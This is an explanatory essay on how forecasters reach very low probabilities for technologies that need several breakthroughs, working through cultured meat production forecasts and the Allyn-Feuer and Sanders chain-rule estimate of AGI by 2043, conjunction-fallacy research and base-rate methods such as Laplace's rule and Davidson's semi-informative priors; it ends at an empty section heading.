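# Very low forecast probabilities for technologies that need several breakthroughs

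## What is being forecast when a technology needs several breakthroughs

Some technologies cannot arrive until people solve several separate problems. Meat grown from animal cells, for instance, will not compete with farmed meat unless someone finds a cheap way to feed the cells, a way to keep very large tanks sterile, and cells that grow well in those tanks. An event that happens only if several others all happen is a conjunction, and each of those events is a step. Forecasters often give such a technology a 1% or lower probability of arriving by a stated year, because every step would have to succeed by then.

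Well-informed people can disagree widely about these probabilities. In 2022 Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave a 20% probability to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043. By AGI he meant, roughly, computer programs that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the same date and almost the same definition, and arrived at 0.4%.

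The fifty-fold gap comes from a disagreement about how much has to go right before 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this kind of AGI rather likely by 2100, and Beckstead put 60% on it by then. The split is not between insiders and outsiders, since Sanders worked at OpenAI and had finished near the top of several forecasting contests. Beckstead's philanthropic fund had offered up to $1.5 million for an analysis that would move his 20% forecast below 3% or above 75%. FTX's bankruptcy ended that contest, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a smaller successor that the funder Open Philanthropy ran.

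### Event, deadline and resolution criteria

A forecasting question contains an event, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the event happened. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. He lost it in December 2024, but a forecaster who had given the 2016 question a low probability had still leaned towards the correct answer, because the deadline had passed.

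Resolution criteria can change a forecast as much as a deadline can. Open Philanthropy described AGI for its contest as "something like" AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders inferred from the funder's interest in existential risk that this meant systems already deployed at scale by 2043. Beckstead was more lenient and would also count AI that could not fill every job but changed the world as profoundly as cheap universal labour would. So some of the difference between 20% and 0.4% comes from different criteria for AGI, though neither text gives enough information to work out how much.

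Under the strict reading, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not count conversational machines as AGI if they were as intelligent as humans, advised governments and wrote best-selling books, but needed outsized computing resources. Nor would they count robots that could do most human labour but cost more than low-wage workers. The 0.4% forecast for AGI is therefore not the probability that such machines will appear.

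Cultured meat shows the effect of a stricter definition more clearly, because one group of forecasters answered several versions of the question. The loosest version would be a laboratory demonstration, which the Dutch pharmacologist Mark Post achieved by August 2013, when he presented a hamburger made of cultured beef. The next version is a product that a company may legally sell, and Seinkmane (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, counted at least eight approved products.

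Whether a technology will be used cheaply at scale is a separate question to forecast. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* reports the pooled forecasts made in late 2021 by a small panel, mostly highly ranked forecasters plus one cultured meat scientist. Meat counted only if more than 51% of it came from cultured animal cells, and producers had to sell the stated tonnage within twelve consecutive months before the end of the year named.

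| Tonnes sold in twelve months, at any price | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| More than 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 10 million | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| More than 50 million | not asked | not asked | 9% |

For comparison, the world produces about 545 million tonnes of conventional meat and seafood a year. The panel's 2031 forecast for the easiest target fell from 15% to 6% when the target also required a wholesale price below $10 per kilogram. Stricter targets add problems that did not arise in making a hamburger in a laboratory. One panellist put the chance of failure at 40% for developing cells with a better metabolism and 25% for keeping factories free of microbes and viruses at an acceptable cost. Another thought that producing 100,000 tonnes at the low price "would require transformative breakthroughs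 in more than one area".

The choice of threshold is open to criticism. Rethink Priorities asked about tonnage because investors can subsidise a low price on a small volume, so restaurant prices are poor evidence of real costs. It also wanted to know whether donors could reduce the suffering of farmed animals, which would require production at high volume. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, judged the method sound but the result misleading, partly because it left out luxury products. Both positions are reasonable. The low probabilities apply only to mass production, and a company that sells expensive cultured tuna at a profit could thrive even if none of the events in the table happened.

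### Probability, odds, base rates and calibration

Some probabilities are based on how often something has happened. Mellers and colleagues, for example, put the annual risk of dying in a flood in the United States at 1 in 8 million, a figure based on counting deaths. For an event that has never occurred, such as the arrival of AGI, a probability is a degree of belief given the evidence, usually explained in terms of bets. Beckstead described his figures as betting odds he considered fair. By that standard, someone who gives an event a 20% probability should be roughly indifferent between buying and selling, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.

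A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. It equals the probability of both events divided by the probability of the assumed one. The cultured meat panel gave 15% to sales of 100,000 tonnes by 2031 and 6% to the same sales at under $10 per kilogram. These figures imply a probability of 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%, that the meat sells for under $10 per kilogram *given* that producers sell that much of it. This is far higher than 6% because, if producers sell that much cultured meat, some of the problems that kept it expensive have probably been solved. Confusing a conditional probability with an unconditional one is an easy way to miscalculate the probability that several events all happen.

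Forecasting questions can also be conditional. Every question in the cultured meat exercise assumed that no transformative AI would arrive first, so the panel's forecasts exclude any help from such a system.

Odds express the same belief as a ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.4% is odds of 1 to 249. The choice of scale can change a pooled forecast for an unlikely technology threefold, even when the individual forecasts stay the same. A plain average of Beckstead's 20% and the 0.4% of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is 10.2%. Rethink Priorities pooled its panel by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which would give about 3% for the same two forecasts.

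The base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If 3 of 30 comparable technologies reached the market within ten years of a first demonstration, the base rate is 10%. The difficulty is deciding which technologies are comparable. Optimists about cultured meat point to solar panels and genome sequencing, whose costs fell sharply. Sceptics reply that cultured meat has to reproduce much of what an animal's body already does well, unlike solar panels, which did not have to copy a plant.

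A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of 500 events given a probability of 0.4%, for example, about two should occur. A single event reveals very little about calibration. If AGI has not arrived by 2043, Beckstead will have given that outcome 80% and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders 99.6%, so it would discredit neither forecast. If AGI does arrive by then, that would count much more heavily against the 0.4% forecast than against Beckstead's 20%.

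### Who makes these forecasts

The best-documented forecasters are the superforecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran four yearly tournaments in which forecasts on geopolitical questions were scored for accuracy. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. At the end of each year it put the most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, in teams together. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average, but according to Mellers and colleagues it held up year after year. The strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts.

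That record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, where forecasters find out soon enough to learn from the result. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of a technology twenty years away. Subject experts know the technical obstacles much better, but few have a scored record of probability forecasts, and people who devote a career to a technology may be unusually optimistic about it.

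Question platforms collect forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Metaculus, one of the larger platforms, worked with Rethink Priorities on a cultured meat tournament. Metaculus' *How Much Cultured Meat Will There be by 2050?* introduces the tournament with growth projections and new questions. Forecasters can keep revising their answers, so an observer can see how forecasts change after news of a supposed breakthrough. Researchers have also begun to put such questions to language models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), each model in a group of three first made a forecast alone, using the question text, the resolution criteria and a package of information, and then revised it after seeing the whole group's reasoning.

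In their long written estimate, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spend dozens of paragraphs on what a step involves before giving it a probability, and they invite readers to substitute their own. Readers can therefore criticize the reasoning far more easily than they could a bare 1% on a forecasting platform. But the whole of a long written estimate usually reflects the judgement of one or two people, who also decided what the steps were.

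### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Much of the evidence about very low forecasts comes from one exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, reports that it had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four stages of forecasting and debate, they joined teams, refined their own probabilities and wrote down their reasons. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and good written reasons. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for volunteers, described planned questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more.

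Some of the 172 questions needed inventive resolution criteria because experts have no agreed test for AGI. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for years after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more the closer they came. Superforecasters did better at this, but their advantage came from predicting one another, which Hadshar concedes may reflect a small social circle whose members have discussed these questions many times. A good reciprocal score is at best indirect evidence that a forecast is accurate.

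The "expert" label also needs care. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that, according to the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

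*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of argument did not materially change either camp's views. It suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought when any embarrassment at being wrong was far in the future. Forecasts did change when the question was narrower. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 1% to human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI had arrived by 2070. The same people's median had been 0.225% without that assumption.

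Very small numbers also depended on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had measured it.

A forecaster facing a technology with several unsolved problems therefore has to decide how small the product of the step probabilities should be, given that solving one problem may make another easier and that some steps may be avoidable. The forecaster also has to decide how that product should change when the deadline moves from 2030 to 2040, and how far below 1% the final probability can go before it implies more knowledge than anyone has.

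## How step probabilities multiply into a small number

The rule for combining steps is the definition of conditional probability, rearranged. If P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B | A) is the probability of B given A, then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that someone finds a cheap way to feed animal cells by 2036. A cheap feed would attract money to cultured meat, so in that case she gives a 50% chance to very large sterile tanks by the same date. The probability of both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If she then gives 70% to cells that grow well in the tanks, assuming both other problems are solved, the probability of all three is 21%. The general form is the chain rule:

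P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The probability that all the steps succeed is the product of each step's probability, given that the steps before it on the forecaster's list succeed. The list need not follow the order in which the steps would happen. Starting with the tanks and then asking about the feed would give the same 30%, provided her probabilities are consistent, so she can use whichever order makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge. If solving one problem didn't change the probability of solving another, she could multiply the unconditional probabilities, but few technologies have steps that independent.

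The chain rule gives the exact probability that all the steps succeed. That product equals the probability of the technology only if every step is necessary and the steps together are sufficient. Leaving out a necessary step makes the product too high, and including an unnecessary one makes it too low.

### How quickly the product shrinks

The following table shows the probability that every step succeeds when all of them have the same conditional probability.

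| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Adding a step lowers the overall probability only slightly if that step is nearly certain. Ten steps at 95% each give the technology about a 60% chance, whereas three steps at 50% each give it a 12.5% chance.

A reader who sees a forecast of 1% usually wants to work backward to how likely each step would have to be. The relevant average is the geometric mean, which for ten steps is the tenth root of the product of their probabilities. If every step had this average probability, the product would be the same.

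| Probability of the whole | Average needed with 3 steps | With 5 steps | With 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| 1% | 22% | 40% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

A forecaster can therefore give a 1% chance to a technology that needs ten breakthroughs and still think that each one will probably happen. If it needs only three, a 1% forecast is much more pessimistic about each one, since the average step has to be near one in five. The last column also shows that, with ten steps, the forecast falls from 1% to 0.1% when the average step falls only from 63% to 50%. A forecaster would struggle to defend either of those averages over the other for a problem that nobody has solved.

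An average step probability can hide large differences between steps. If nine steps are certain and one has a 1% chance, the product is also 1%, and the whole argument depends on that one step.

### The ten steps to AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their 0.4% forecast with the chain rule, and their essay is probably the fullest published example of the method. Their limit of $25 an hour for nearly all valuable tasks covers running the software, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the training cost. They set the limit high, above the 90th percentile of human labour income, so that the forecast would not depend on a technicality about price.

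Many of the steps come from the definition of AGI. The AI must be able to do nearly all tasks, including plumbing and nursing, so it needs cheap robots. The limit of $25 an hour adds a step about running costs, and the requirement to replace human workers across the economy adds one about the supply of chips and electricity. Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded, and the last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that point.

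| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
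| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the algorithms step 60%. Nobody knew how to write the algorithms in 2023, but progress was promising and effort was accelerating. They gave faster learning a lower figure because humans need years to acquire many skills and learn from the consequences of one attempt before making the next, so an AI that learned in the same way might not finish its training by 2043. The 16% for running costs, the lowest figure on the list, combines a guess about how much computation AGI requires with a forecast of how cheap computation will become. The step for chips and power also depends heavily on how much computation AGI requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think manufacturing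 would be easy if the world needed about 100,000 silicon wafers for AGI and nearly impossible if it needed a billion.

Some of the derailment probabilities are themselves products of other probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose that a severe depression occurs about once in 200 years, which is roughly a 10% chance in twenty years, and that a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI beyond 2043. Multiplying the two gives a 5% chance of derailment by depression, and so a 95% chance of avoiding it. For war, they mainly considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because the resulting sanctions would stop most of the world's AI chip production even without a wider conflict.

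The five technical steps multiply to about 1.1% and the five steps for avoiding derailment to about 38%, which gives 0.4% overall. A reader who dismisses every worry about war, regulation, pandemics and depressions still gets 1.1%. Nearly all of the drop from 100% comes from the first three technical steps, which multiply to 3.8%.

Several of these figures would be very different if they did not assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a world on its way to cheap AGI to build chip factories and power stations far faster than the world did in 2023, so their 46% is well above the probability they would give such an expansion without that assumption. But for some steps, assuming success made them more pessimistic. They argue that if the United States were about to have AGI, Russia could expect to lose its export market and its military standing, and might respond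 aggressively. Governments would also be more likely to regulate a technology that was visibly about to take people's jobs.

### Whether ten numbers must give a low answer

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", so a sceptic should ask whether the framework is fair. They say it would be unfair if it overlooked parallel routes to AGI or used unconditional probabilities where conditional ones belong. They believe they avoided both mistakes, citing the differences between their conditional and unconditional figures and the use of steps general enough to cover many designs. The one firm commitment they acknowledge is that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors made in expensive factories and powered by electricity.

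The number of steps in a forecast matters less than the paper suggests. A forecaster can divide a step or merge two without changing the answer, as long as the conditional probabilities are consistent. The paper's introduction groups its ten steps into approximately seven events. Avoiding a slowdown chosen by humans or AI counts as one event, at 63%, and avoiding delays from war, pandemics and depressions counts as another, at about 60%. The product is still 0.4%. Ten steps at 95% each would have given 60%. The AGI forecast is low because the geometric mean of its ten steps is only 58%.

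When a forecast multiplies many steps, the total can be high only if the forecaster is very confident in every step, and few people feel 95% sure that someone will solve an open problem by a given year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predict that readers who put in their own numbers will find it hard to get above 10%. Changing one or two of the figures is not enough. Raising the 16% for running costs to certainty brings the product to 2.5%. Making faster learning certain as well brings it to 6%, and also guaranteeing the expansion of chips and power brings it to about 14%.

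Raising all ten steps together looks less demanding. Beckstead's 20% would need a geometric mean of about 85% per step, compared with 58% for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. A difference of 27 percentage points on a typical step is enough to make their forecasts for the whole event differ fifty-fold. Two sensible people could easily differ that much about an unsolved problem. But it would be odd for them to differ that much in the same direction on all ten steps unless they disagreed about something that affects every step, such as how much AI will speed up its own development.

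### How errors compound

Small errors in the steps are hard to notice individually, but they become a large error in the product if they all go the same way. If a technology has ten steps whose correct conditional probabilities are 80% each, the correct forecast is 10.7%. A forecaster who sets each step a tenth too low, at 72%, gets 3.7%, which is about 35% of the correct forecast because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35. Setting each step a tenth too high, at 88%, gives 28%.

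Errors do much less harm when they go in both directions. If five of the ten steps are a tenth too low and the other five a tenth too high, the product is still about 95% of its correct value. The danger in a long list is that most of the errors go the same way, and caution is a common cause. Many people dislike giving a probability as high as 95% to anything uncertain. With ten steps, a forecaster who never goes above 80% cannot give the whole more than 11%, however good the evidence, and one who stops at 90% cannot go above 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, calls the resulting mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

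Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave three steps a probability above 80%, all of them derailment steps. They gave none of their five technical steps more than 60%. Raising all five to 80% would increase their forecast from 0.4% to about 12%. This doesn't show that 80% is the better figure, but because the result changes so much, anyone checking the forecast should ask whether the same habit of caution affected all five estimates.

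The steps with the lowest probabilities also deserve the most scrutiny, because changing them by the same number of percentage points has a larger effect on the product. Raising the 16% for running costs to 26% would raise the forecast for AGI from 0.40% to 0.65%. Raising the probability of avoiding derailment by pandemics from 90% to 100% would raise the forecast only to 0.44%. Adding any necessary step missing from the list would lower the forecast.

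### Why forecasters multiply at all

The main reason to estimate each step separately, even though errors compound in this way, is that people tend to overestimate the probability that several things will all happen when they judge it without calculating. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer their framework partly to correct this tendency, and say that the result surprised them too.

Much of the evidence comes from simple gambles whose correct probabilities are known. Bar-Hillel, in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), asked people to choose between two bets, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, with each marble put back before the next draw. A significant majority preferred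 the seven draws, even though the probability of seven reds is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw.

Most participants made the opposite mistake when one success was enough. They chose the single 50% draw over a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles, although that bet wins 52% of the time. In technology forecasts, the two mistakes would lead people to overrate any single plan that needs many successes and to underrate the chance that at least one of several plans will work. The correct probabilities in these bets were only two percentage points apart, so the choices show the direction of the bias but very little about its size.

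Tversky and Kahneman explain both mistakes by anchoring, which means starting from an available number and adjusting it too little. People start with the 90% for a single draw and do not lower it enough. In another of their experiments, two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median guess was 512 when the numbers were in ascending order and 2,250 when they were in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Adjusting too little gives too low an answer here because the product grows as more numbers are multiplied, but it gives too high an answer for probabilities, whose product shrinks. Tversky and Kahneman apply this to new product development, where a series of events must all occur and people are unduly optimistic that a plan will succeed or finish on time.

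People sometimes even judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. This can't be right, because each further factor in the chain rule is at most 1 and so can't increase the product. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and chose whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

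The same paper also includes experiments on real forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about disasters and other events in 1983. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

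Three months later the researchers put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The added condition should have lowered the forecast but more than tripled it, apparently because an invasion gave people a reason to imagine the suspension. A company's roadmap might similarly raise forecasts for its technology, since describing how each breakthrough leads to the next makes the outcome easier to imagine while adding more conditions that must be met.

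One objection to the Linda result is that students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer would be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Betting and training each reduced the error somewhat. When another group of students imagined they could win $10 by betting on one of the two statements, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. The error is much rarer when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities.

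Knowledge of the subject gave less protection. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath, physicians tended to rank partial paralysis together with shortness of breath above partial paralysis alone. The average error rate across five such problems was 91%. Technical experts may therefore need to do the arithmetic as much as anyone does.

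### Very small products

Most of these experiments used moderate probabilities or only compared two events. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, tested smaller products directly. He showed people sets of three spinners and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black area. The correct answers were 12.5%, 1.6% and 0.2%. As a group, the participants greatly overestimated these probabilities. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability of the least likely spinner, and even they tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. These results are a reason to suspect that when someone's unaided impression is that a technology has a 2% chance, multiplying the probabilities of its steps would give a lower figure.

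Fischhoff also describes a dilemma in estimating rare events. People have trouble combining the probabilities of several steps, which is a reason to ask about the whole event. But they have little experience of events with a probability of 0.2% and a better sense of more likely ones, which is a reason to ask about the parts. Multiplying the estimates on paper avoids some of the dilemma, because the forecaster has to judge only the parts.

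Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much of the error comes from combining probabilities. In their study, 29 students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes until they had seen enough to learn the proportion of solid and striped marbles in each. The students, who could earn a bonus for accuracy, then estimated the probability of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, and of drawing given kinds from two boxes at once. On average, their estimates were 3 to 4 percentage points too high for one box and 17 to 18 points too high for two. More experience with the boxes did not reduce the error for two boxes.

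For most participants, a weighted average with extra weight on the less likely event predicted the estimates better than multiplication did. With boxes of 50% and 80%, multiplying gives 40%, while an average that puts four-fifths of the weight on the lower figure gives 56%. An average of any number of steps can never fall below the least likely one. Nilsson and colleagues tested only pairs of events, but someone who treated the ten steps to AGI in the same way could not get below 16%, the probability for running costs, which is far above 0.4%.

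In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave participants memory aids for the single probabilities. Participants overestimated less, and multiplication predicted their answers better. This supports writing down the step probabilities before combining them. But the students in these experiments could learn the proportions by watching draws from the boxes, while a forecaster has no comparable sample for an unsolved problem.

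## How the probability of solving one problem is estimated

Forecasters have to estimate the probability of each step from indirect evidence, because an unsolved problem cannot be sampled repeatedly. They may use records of other problems, the years already spent on this one, success rates in fields that record them, the gap between a required level of performance and the current trend, or an expert's opinion. These methods can give very different answers. To compare them, suppose researchers have worked on a problem for 40 years without solving it, and a forecaster wants the probability that they will solve it in the next ten.

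### Base rates of solved problems

The simplest input is a list of similar problems, with the dates when people posed and solved them. Mathematics has good records of this kind because a conjecture (a proposed but unproved statement) usually has a known origin and a clear resolution. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal) describes a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group estimated the fraction still open after a given number of years. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely, so about half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after being proposed.

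A half-life of 117 years implies a chance of about 1 in 170 that mathematicians resolve an open conjecture in any one year, and about 6% over ten years. The yearly chance stays constant on an exponential curve, so the 40 years of failure in the example don't change it.

The list is biased in several ways. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make solutions look too frequent. But a conjecture may also become famous because it is hard, which would make solutions look too rare. The rate of solutions may also be changing. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026 to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. If AI systems keep resolving old conjectures, a half-life based on two or three centuries of human work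 will be too long.

Lists of predicted inventions are a closer comparison for technology forecasts than conjectures are. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade the list on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% of the predictions counted as accurate. The best-rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

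In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. If the chance of success was the same each year, 45% over 33 years corresponds to about 17% over ten years, and 80% to about 39%.

These figures are probably too high for a typical unsolved problem, because Kahn and Wiener listed only innovations they considered very likely. Some entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were also too vague to grade reliably. The list mixes open scientific problems with inventions that mainly needed investment, so it gives no separate rate for steps that nobody knows how to complete.

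### Years of effort without success

When no comparable list exists, a forecaster can start from the failures so far. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After *n* years of failure and no success, the rule gives this probability for the next year:

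P(success next year) = 1 / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 40 years without success, the probability of success in the next year is therefore 1/42, or 2.4%. The probability of failing in all of the next ten years is 41/42 × 42/43 × … × 50/51, which simplifies to 41/51. That leaves about a 20% chance of success within ten years.

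Laplace's rule needs no knowledge of the problem, which is also its main weakness. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to AGI, which he defined by cognitive tasks only, so robots aren't required. He counted 64 years of failure from 1956, the usual date for the start of AI as a field, and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But applied in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research takes would have believed either figure. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises to 99%.

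Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the probability of success in the first year, using whatever is known about similar projects. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a prior being a probability that someone holds before looking at more specific evidence. If the first-year probability is 1/N, then after *n* years of failure his preferred version gives:

P(success next year) = 1 / (N + n)

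Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. Choosing 1/300 initially implies an even chance of success within about 300 years. After 40 years of failure, the probability of success is 1/340 for the next year and about 3% for the next ten years.

Davidson preferred probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100 for AGI, with 1/300 as his central estimate. One reason was that scientific fields often achieve their main aims eventually. The median time in 11 successful examples was 75 years. Because he had chosen only successes, he assumed a lower chance of 25% within a hundred years, which corresponds to 1/300. He also used the mathematical conjectures, whose rate is 1 in 170 a year, but considered them the least informative comparison even though they had the best data.

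The following table applies these methods to the same example, a problem that has resisted 40 years of work.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Davidson's method, starting at 1/1000 | 1% |
| Davidson's method, starting at 1/300 | 3% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% |
| Davidson's method, starting at 1/100 | 7% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, all fields | 17% |
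| Laplace's rule | 20% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, computers and communication | 39% |

If a technology requires solving three such problems and they are independent, a 39% chance of solving each gives about a 6% chance of solving all three, while a 3% chance of solving each gives about 0.003%. The choice of comparison can therefore affect the forecast more than any later calculation.

Failure so far is weaker evidence than it seems. If the yearly chance of success starts at 1/300, 40 years of failure lower it only to 1/340. Davidson concludes that anyone who uses his method and puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Likewise, a forecaster who gives a single step a 1% chance of success within ten years because "people have tried for decades" needs another reason to think the step was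 that hard in the first place.

Years are also a crude measure of effort. A field that doubles its researchers may get through more trials in the next decade than in the previous three. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he measures research in researcher-years, and to 15% when he counts growth in the computing power used to develop AI. After weighing these versions and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

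### Davidson on goals with several parts

Davidson also considered AGI as a conjunction, in which researchers must achieve several independent goals, each with its own semi-informative prior. The chance of completing the full set in a given year is very low early on, when hardly any goals could be finished, then rises and later slowly falls. This is more realistic than his basic model, in which AGI is most likely to arrive in the first year of research.

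In Davidson's comparison, splitting AGI into more goals slightly raises its estimated probability. Starting from 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with a single goal, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because he keeps the total probability of AGI within the first hundred years of research fixed, so splitting the goal moves some of that probability from the early decades, when AGI did not arrive, to the later ones. He also assumes only that at least one goal was unmet in 2020, so all the others may already be complete.

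Forecasts such as the one by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start differently, by naming the steps that are still missing. Davidson accepts that knowing several goals remain might lower his estimate. He says the estimate would be very low if one assumed that AGI has a hundred independent parts and is so hard that it has almost no chance of arriving within a century of effort. He thinks it unreasonable to be confident in these assumptions, but reasonable to give them some weight.

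A forecaster who applies Davidson's method to each missing step should not simply reuse his figure of 1/300. Davidson chose such a low figure partly because AGI seems to have many parts, so giving 1/300 to every part and then multiplying counts the difficulty twice.

### Measured success rates by stage

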